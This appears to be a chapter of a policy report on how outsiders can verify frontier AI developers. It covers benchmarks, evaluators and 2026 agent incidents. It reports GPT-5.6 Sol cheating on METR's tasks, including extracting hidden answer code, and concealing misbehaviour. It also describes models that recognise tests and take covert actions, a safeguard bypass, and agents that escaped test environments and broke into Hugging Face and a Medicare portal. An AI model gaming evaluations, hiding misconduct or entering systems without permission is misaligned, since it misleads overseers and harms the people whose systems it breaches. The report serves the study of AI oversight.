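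*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures the correlation between models' errors on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, the measure is how often they picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two good models therefore don't count as alike merely because both are usually right.

| | Helm (Stanford) | Hugging Face |
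|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, if models chose at random | 33% | 13% |
| Same wrong answer, observed average | 60% | 42% |
| Increase if the models share a developer | 2 points | 7 points |
| Increase if the models share an architecture | not measured | 8 points |

On Helm, how often two models gave the same wrong answer depended more on their accuracy than on who built them. Kim and colleagues' figures imply that two models from different companies give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time if both are of average accuracy, and about 74 per cent of the time if both are one standard deviation more accurate. A buyer who compares the answers of the two best models may therefore get less of a second opinion than one who compares those of two mediocre models.

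Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and both be marked wrong, which would make accurate models look more alike. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, but if both models choose one, they still share an error.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X3 chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Kuma could trace the ancestors of climate models through published papers, but outsiders have no such record for most commercial language models.

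Developers who share no code can still train their models on text from the same earlier models. Research in 2025 found that text generated by one model can be effective in the later stages of training another. Models trained on web text also learn from what earlier models wrote, and according to one estimate cited by Stanford HAI, machines have produced about half of newly published online text since January 2025. Companies disclose so little about their data that outsiders cannot tell how much of it comes from the same few models.

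As a result, people may get the same mistaken judgment wherever they turn. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to rank the same CVs and interviewing the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview at all. If the employers' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 0.3 per cent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the gap is a fault. But when one model misjudged an applicant, another was less likely to correct the mistake.

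### Using one model to mark another

Researchers often use one model, called the judge, to mark another's answers. Suppose the judge would itself get 80 of 100 questions right and the model it marks gets 60 right. Both are right on 55 questions and both wrong on 15. The judge accepts any answer it would have given itself, including a wrong one. If the two models give the same wrong answer on a third of the 15, the judge accepts 55 + 5 = 60 answers, which happens to match the true score. If they do so on 60 per cent of the 15, it accepts 55 + 9 = 64.

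Now suppose the same judge marks a better model, which gets 90 right, and both are wrong on eight questions. Both are right on 78, and the judge also accepts about five shared mistakes, so the model scores 83. The judge has rejected 12 correct answers because it would have got those questions wrong.

Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real judges, which inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company, and marked down stronger ones. This is a problem for a frontier developer, whose newest model may be better than any available judge. The measurements cover models from 2025 or earlier and mostly multiple-choice questions, so the percentages may not apply to a 2026 model writing software. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating every combination of judge and model against answers already known to be correct, which still requires somebody to obtain those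 answers another way.

Wan and colleagues show a safer way to use a model as a checker. They built a search program on Anthropic's Claude 4 to look for disclosures by six companies, including Anthropic. For each company, on average, it found information the team had missed on 13 of the 100 items and missed information the team had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so a person reviewed everything. The program's mistakes did little harm because it only suggested where to look, and the team could read the documents itself.

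### What still puts pressure on developers

Competition produces some disclosure. Twelve of the 13 companies in the transparency index published tests of what their models could do, since good results attract customers. Only four evaluated risks before release and published the results at launch. Competition rewards companies for exposing rivals' exaggerations, but not for reporting their own problems.

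Protest can also work, as it did when scientists pressed DeepMind to release the code for AlphaFold 3. Those scientists could see that the code was missing, but outsiders don't know which internal test results a developer has withheld, so only its staff can object. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns about risks.

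Open-weight models limit how far frontier developers can get ahead of everyone else. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched what closed models could do six to seven months earlier. Outsiders can therefore study fairly recent abilities in a model they can run themselves. They learn less about the newest closed models, which have different weights and may have different faults.

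OpenAI's competitors can't check its models the way a few physics groups check each other's work, because they have neither its data nor a full account of its methods. Physics provides the best evidence that a few developers can be enough. The few groups that corrected the muon prediction could read one another's methods, and the two laboratories that review each other's warheads can each model the other's designs. Even when AlphaFold 2 had no equal, CASP could test it against unpublished experiments, but for much of what people ask a general-purpose model to do, there are no forthcoming results to test it against.

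## Public benchmarks as a comparison of commercial models

Benchmark scores are one kind of result that AI companies publish and outsiders can compare. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a leaderboard ranks models by their scores. Leaderboards look much like the organised comparisons that climate and protein scientists run, and a hospital or ministry that can't inspect the models can at least see which does best on the same questions. How much it should conclude from the ranking depends on who wrote the questions, who ran the models and with what settings, and who decided which scores to publish.

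Four well-known examples differ considerably in these respects. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. FrontierMath, from Epoch AI, is a set of mathematics problems, the hardest of which can take experts weeks. SWE-bench, in two versions called Verified and Pro, tests whether a model can fix or extend real software. On Chatbot Arena, which LMArena operates, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

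| Benchmark | Where the tasks come from | Who runs the models | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize designs the games | ARC Prize | 25 sample games |
| FrontierMath | Mathematicians write them for Epoch AI, largely with OpenAI's money | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for its own models | 12 problems, though OpenAI sees many more |
| SWE-bench | Past changes to software projects | Anyone, including the developers | All the tasks in Verified, and 731 in Pro |
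| Chatbot Arena | Visitors type them in | LMArena | A fraction of the prompts and votes |

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying moves. People can solve all the games. A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. It also depends on the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model, sends back its moves and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still see.

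In July 2026 OpenAI objected to the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, with which its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives two reasons for the low score. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3 per cent with this harness and 38.3 per cent when OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, as it does in its own products.

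ARC Prize now reports results from both a Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and a Provider Adapter harness, which uses each company's own memory features. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives Astra's scores at six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
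| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, are each the best of six runs and come from different effort settings. The harness affected the scores more than the effort setting did. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.

It isn't obvious which column a buyer should use. A company choosing a product wants to know how it performs with its memory features, which favours the Provider Adapter. The adapter is also closer to CMIP, where each climate centre runs its own model. But it preserves a reasoning state that ARC Prize can't read, so the foundation can confirm Astra's score without seeing what the model carried from one move to the next. The Standard harness keeps only notes that anyone can read, and it treats every company alike, although it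 may suit some companies' training better than others'.

The serious mistake is to compare scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including TNW's own launch story, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. In the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, which is still a remarkable rise.

### Mistakes in the marking

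In May 2026 Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The next month it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42 per cent in total, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that scores then rose across the board while the ranking stayed similar. So the old scores ranked the models' mathematical ability fairly well, even though they were a poor measure of how good each model was.

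The SWE-bench tasks had worse problems. A model passes a task if its code passes tests that the model can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 of the 500 tasks in Verified and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of those 138. For example, one set of tests calls a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. OpenAI had picked the 138 tasks because its o3 model did not solve them consistently. The audit was therefore suited to finding faults that made scores too low, but it would mostly have missed tests so lax that bad code passed.

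OpenAI also found that models from three companies had been trained on some of the tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task and its official fix when given only the task's identification number.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and later withdrew that recommendation too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, engineers judged 249 of Pro's 731 public tasks broken, and an automated review supervised by a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Yet the best models had passed 80.3 per cent of them. If 30 per cent are broken, a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the set. Lax tests would explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial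 Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' edit histories.

OpenAI sells coding models, so it has an interest in which coding tests people trust, but here others reached similar conclusions. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a check of the whole set that judged 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable, and says the benchmark's maintainers did not reply when told. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes reproducing the result that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. That is good evidence that OpenAI reported its score honestly, although the benchmark still contains the broken tasks.

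### Who paid for FrontierMath

OpenAI commissioned the first 300 FrontierMath problems and owns them. It has access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI withholds. Epoch AI first acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, but did not mention OpenAI's access. The access became public in January 2025, after a complaint titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* appeared on the forum LessWrong. According to the complaint, mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided emailing about their problems, and many did not know that OpenAI was involved.

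Epoch AI largely accepted the criticism. Its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to name the company, though it could have told contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI remains free to test any model and publish the results. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said in the LessWrong discussion that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. One contributor asked how anybody would check. Others pointed out that a company can benefit without training on the problems, by testing many experimental versions of a model on them and keeping whatever works.

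In 2025 OpenAI could see 28 of the 48 hardest problems that Epoch AI used for testing, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, including five of the withheld ones. The model therefore solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 11 per cent of those it had seen, the opposite of what cheating would produce, although the numbers are tiny. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* now claims 98 per cent on the corrected set, or about one problem missed. If Epoch AI still withholds the same problems, Astra must have solved nearly all of them.

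Settings again seem to matter more than access. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath for an earlier model, o3-mini, while Epoch AI measured 11 per cent. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better surrounding software, more computing time or a different selection of problems, but could not tell which.

### The best of 27 variants

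Chatbot Arena rates models using people's votes rather than a fixed answer key. It turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which accounts for the strength of each opponent. A chatbot rated 20 points above another should win about 53 per cent of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) reported that LMArena let some companies test many unreleased variants and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which submits models to LMArena, and they disclose this.

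Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when the variants are equally good. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* mentions one model that was submitted twice and scored 1,069 and then 1,054, with margins of error of roughly 20 to 27 points. LMArena rightly says that such a gap is ordinary noise, but a company that picks the higher score benefits from that noise. Suppose that each rating has a margin of ±20 points, or a standard deviation of about 10 if the margin is a 95 per cent interval. On average, the highest of k such ratings then exceeds the true rating by 10 times a factor that grows with k.

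| Variants tested | Average inflation of the best score | After as many fresh votes again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |

The last column reflects LMArena's main defence, that new votes on the released model dilute the luck in the old ones. If half the votes are new, half the inflation remains. LMArena puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it disappears as votes accumulate. A simulation by Singh and colleagues showed gains of more than 100 points, but LMArena objects that they chose the amount of noise arbitrarily. Given the margins LMArena quotes, the objection is sound. The inflation is still enough to reorder models with similar ratings, particularly in the first weeks after release, when the press is paying attention.

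LMArena also argues that a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. That is reasonable if the variants really differ and the company then releases the one it tested. Singh and colleagues say that nothing guaranteed this, while LMArena says it has only published results for publicly available models.

Part of the remaining dispute is about definitions. LMArena complained that Singh and colleagues put open models' share of the contests at 8.8 per cent when the true share was 40.9 per cent. The 8.9 per cent in one version of the paper covers only fully open-source models, and open-weight models account for another 29.7 per cent. The total of 38.6 per cent is close to LMArena's figure.

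Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score, including those of withdrawn variants, and to limit each company to perhaps three private tests at a time. In its reply, LMArena committed to neither. It promised instead to state that every company may test several variants, to mark retired models, and to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes arrive if the company tested more than ten variants at once. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response did not address the unpublished scores, which he thought would reveal a lot about how well companies build models. CASP, by contrast, publishes every prediction.

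### What a scientific comparison would add

Public AI benchmarks fall furthest short of scientific model comparisons such as CMIP in sharing model output. Anyone can reanalyse the output in CMIP's archive, but most AI leaderboards publish only a number. LMArena says anyone can audit its leaderboard with the data it releases, but it releases only part of what it collects. Epoch AI shows full records of its tests only for the public FrontierMath problems, because the other records would reveal the private problems. CASP avoids this difficulty because experimenters keep supplying new protein structures, but commissioned mathematics problems are expensive to replace. One LessWrong commenter estimated that FrontierMath had cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

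Companies can also change or withdraw a commercial model at will, whereas climate centres record which version produced which file. Singh and colleagues counted 205 of 243 public models that LMArena had quietly removed from its contests, although its official list gave 47. A model's rating depends on which opponents it faced, so a model removed early is hard to compare with one added late.

People also disagree about what the scores predict. A climate model's temperature for 1990 can be checked against thermometer readings, while a pass on SWE-bench is supposed to indicate programming skill, and a win in the Arena shows which answer visitors preferred, which may not be the true one. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes one response, a benchmark of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve and whose solutions a computer can verify. The answers can't leak because nobody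 has found them yet. The method works only for questions of this kind, and people rarely ask chatbots such questions.

In November 2024 the government AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Singapore led a joint test of one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, covering general knowledge, invented facts and answers in several languages. They did this partly to learn how much small differences in method change the results. Unlike CMIP, the exercise gave many testers the same model, which is the better design for measuring how much of a score comes from the tester. Because Llama's weights were public, every institute could test an identical model. The American and British institutes also jointly tested two closed models before their release in 2024, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. For those models, only the companies could confirm that the versions tested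 were the ones they later sold.

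## Outside evaluators: what they are allowed to see and what they can conclude

Most leaderboards compare models that companies already sell. A few organisations also test models before release, if the developer lets them. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian non-profit that measures how much work a model can do without help. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after three years as an OpenAI researcher, partly because she thought a neutral outsider should develop such tests, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their users or developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to contain them.

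### The terms of an evaluation

An evaluation starts with an agreement. Before METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided:

- the final model, and a version with its safeguards removed, both through an online connection that returns answers but does not hand over the weights
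- the model's raw *chain of thought*, the working text it writes before it answers
- a guide to running the model in OpenAI's own coding software
- updated answers to a questionnaire about risk inside the company.

METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI's review would look only for confidential material, and METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

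METR takes no payment for this work, although developers give it access and free use of their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since March 2023, 12 of them done in partnership with the developer. The other three were of DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which have open weights, so METR did not need permission.

Even an evaluator that a company has let in may not get to test the version customers will use. In April 2026 AISI's experts found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that testers it had brought in had confirmed the fix, but AISI was unable to run proper tests on the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The finding clearly did some good, but the public still had only OpenAI's word that the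 released safeguards worked. Florida, by contrast, suspends a hurricane model if the version in use differs enough from the one its commission accepted.

### Whether asking questions is enough

In early 2024 outside evaluators could usually do little more than send a model questions and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that this was too little. A tester who sees only answers finds a fault only by chance, by asking a question that triggers it, and then can't tell what caused it. With the weights, the tester can search for faults systematically, examine the model's internal activity, and train it further to find out whether an ability that seems to be missing is only suppressed. Documents about the training data, methods and internal tests help the tester decide where to look. Because developers worried about leaks,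 the paper suggested that evaluators could work under legal and physical controls, for example on the developer's premises.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors must at least be able to put questions to the system. The answers give evidence about the system itself, which documents do not, and questioning works on any design and carries less risk of leaks. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Its most doubtful claim is that answers to test questions are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, which is true only if the model behaves the same way during testing.

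By 2026 evaluators were getting some of what Casper and colleagues had asked for, mostly internal records. Between February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They also let METR review unpublished evidence about how they control AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their unpublished evidence could appear in the public report but had no editorial control over the report, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, which readers could not have judged for themselves.

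### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's main measurement is a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Models usually succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones. METR fits a curve to the results to find the time horizon.

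Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

An invented example shows why this ruins the measurement. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves six honestly, cheats on eight and fails the other six. The table shows its success rate under three ways of treating the cheating, next to METR's real estimates for Sol.

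| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | Sol's time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 6 of 20, or 30% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 6 of 12, or 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | 14 of 20, or 70% | over 270 hours | not given |

The model behaves the same way in every row of the example, but its horizon is below, exactly or above 16 hours depending on the row. For Sol, the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The middle interval extends up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

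METR usually counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for measuring what a model achieves within the rules, but it underrates a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved without cheating. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts can also skew the result, because Sol's cheating was not spread randomly across tasks, and discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three resulting numbers a robust measurement.

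To choose between the estimates, METR would have to know how Sol would have done on the same tasks without cheating, and no record contains that. METR could close the loopholes and run the tasks again, or reword the instructions, since it thinks the wording affects how often models cheat. But it would be measuring the model under different conditions. An estimate of 270 hours is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Access to the weights would probably not have helped much. METR needed longer tasks that were harder to cheat on, and those are slow and expensive to write.

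METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, and so did not meet OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. The judgment seems reasonable, but METR had to base it on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, because its own test had failed.

METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught Sol concealing misbehaviour and that OpenAI had told METR about it. METR thought the company would therefore probably notice something worse. This evidence is limited because OpenAI could report only incidents that its monitoring caught. METR acknowledges the problem and writes that it could become more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that tests before release can't rule out that possibility.

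### Models that recognise a test

While testing Sol, METR noticed that the model reasoned about its test environment. Apollo Research has studied this behaviour, known as *evaluation awareness*, with OpenAI. In 2025 they trained two OpenAI models to stop taking covert actions, such as lying or sabotage. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions by one of the models, o3, fell from 13.0 to 0.4 per cent. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work showing that models behave differently when they know they are being tested or watched. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models recognising the test.

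A model's ability to recognise tests can have a large effect on its safety score. Suppose a model deceives people in 10 per cent of the cases it takes to be real and in 1 per cent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, evaluators will measure deception in 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per cent of the tests. If its successor deceives at the same two rates but recognises 95 per cent of the tests, the measured rate falls to about 1.5 per cent. The successor looks nearly twice as honest, but its users still face deception in 10 per cent of cases.

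Access to the reasoning text helps evaluators because a model sometimes writes there that it suspects a test. It helps less if the developer has trained the model to keep such remarks out of the text, and METR praised OpenAI for not doing this. Evaluators can also study records of real work inside the company, where the model is not being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, warned in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to be sure that results reveal much about a model beyond the settings in which it was tested.

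Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds two more reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. A model can do harm inside the company long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and on how staff respond to a warning, which nobody can learn about by questioning the model.

### What rivals found in each other's models

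In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and published the results in August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models were good at following the right instructions when a user's request conflicted with the developer's rules, but were easier to talk out of their safeguards than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, so they made fewer false statements but were also less useful. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as its own models or better, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. It also found that nearly all the models from both companies, apart from o3, tended to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

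Companies that compete for the same customers have a motive to find fault with each other's models, so Anthropic's praise of o3 is more credible than its criticism of GPT-4o. The exercise also put each model through tests that its developer had not designed, which made the methods somewhat independent. It was much shallower than the weapons laboratories' reviews, since neither company could rebuild the other's model. The models were already public, so the results came too late to affect their release, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the results appeared.

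### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". Independent evaluators who work inside a company are called *embedded evaluators*.

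Anthropic said its evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training and speak to staff. It named the consultancy Accenture as the first evaluator, and in October it also gave METR employee-level access. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, with decades of practice to draw on, and argued that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the internal documents.

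On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table is based on the terms OpenAI and the evaluators have described.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
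| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding good results | Samples of the model at different stages, its transcripts and the monitoring records, for that run |
| Transluce, a non-profit laboratory | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour are | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests |
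| Goodfire, which studies the insides of neural networks | What happens inside models during training | Internal models, analysed with Goodfire's own tools |

This is more access than outsiders had a year earlier, but less than an employee has. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's evaluators may speak only to staff whom OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to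 other staff, that no standard for this kind of work exists yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The choice of topics is another limit. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the four projects but points out that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

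The publication rules are better than in some earlier work. When METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system in July and August, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Apollo and Transluce may now explain publicly how deletions affected their conclusions, and OpenAI has agreed not to demand deletions from Apollo's reports merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include the most capable ones.

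Transluce planned to start in early December 2026, so its six weeks will end in January at the earliest. Work under the November agreements has barely begun, so only their terms can be judged for now.

### Whether dependent evaluators can be believed

Critics object that evaluators depend on developers for money, staff and access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much of what outsiders investigate. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

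Financial dependence is one of the easier problems for outside evaluators to deal with. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, and Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Accenture's position is much weaker because Anthropic pays it directly and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Goodfire's case is less clear. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire refused.

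People move between the two sides too, as Barnes did. OpenAI approves the individuals Transluce sends, and its protocols for embedded work include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. An evaluator who hears only from confident or approved employees will miss things.

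Evaluators' dependence on developers for access is the hardest to remove, because a developer that dislikes an evaluator's findings can choose not to invite it back. There is some evidence that METR does not soften its reports to keep its access. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk from AI-accelerated research was low, and wrote that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions were badly framed.

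Anthropic did not withdraw access after this criticism. METR went on to study, with much deeper access, how much AI was speeding up research at the company. In November it published an estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. When an evaluator changes its mind after seeing internal records, that is good evidence that the records matter. But Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, including the analysis of what might slow progress down, so readers have to trust METR for part of the reasoning.

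Developers have secrets to protect. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Security is a good reason to make evaluators use company devices on company premises, but a weaker reason to let OpenAI choose which of its employees they can question.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or deletions, it can appeal to executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report and can act on it, but the published terms give Transluce no power to delay a release. The agreement lasts only six weeks.

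## The 2026 agent incidents: what developers disclosed and what outsiders found

In 2026, AI agents from several companies got into computer systems they had no permission to enter. The agents were mostly being trained or tested, so their developers held most of the records. But some victims also had records, and in one case outside researchers saw the developer's records. The incidents therefore test how far a developer's own account can justify relying on that developer.

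### Who spoke first

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and copied non-public files. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, and Google confirmed an incident in a test of its Gemini model.

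| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | Who disclosed it first | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July | 5 days to the victim's announcement, 9 to OpenAI's discovery |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | OpenAI, by email to the agency on 10 September | 84 days |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | By 30 July | Anthropic, on 30 July | Over three months for the earliest |
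| Gemini test | May | By September | The press, before Google confirmed it in September | About four months |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to files the agents had stored elsewhere, including Hugging Face passwords and keys. OpenAI passed these on to Hugging Face, which had already cancelled some of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. OpenAI would probably have found the break-in without Hugging Face's announcement, since the alert came from OpenAI's own systems. But if Hugging Face had not cut the agents off on 13 July, the attack could have continued for another week.

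OpenAI noticed the Medicare breach after 54 days, during a review of old records, and took another 30 days to report it. It emailed its report to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, checked once a day. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* notes that Australia's defence minister had met Sam Altman about a week before OpenAI sent the email.

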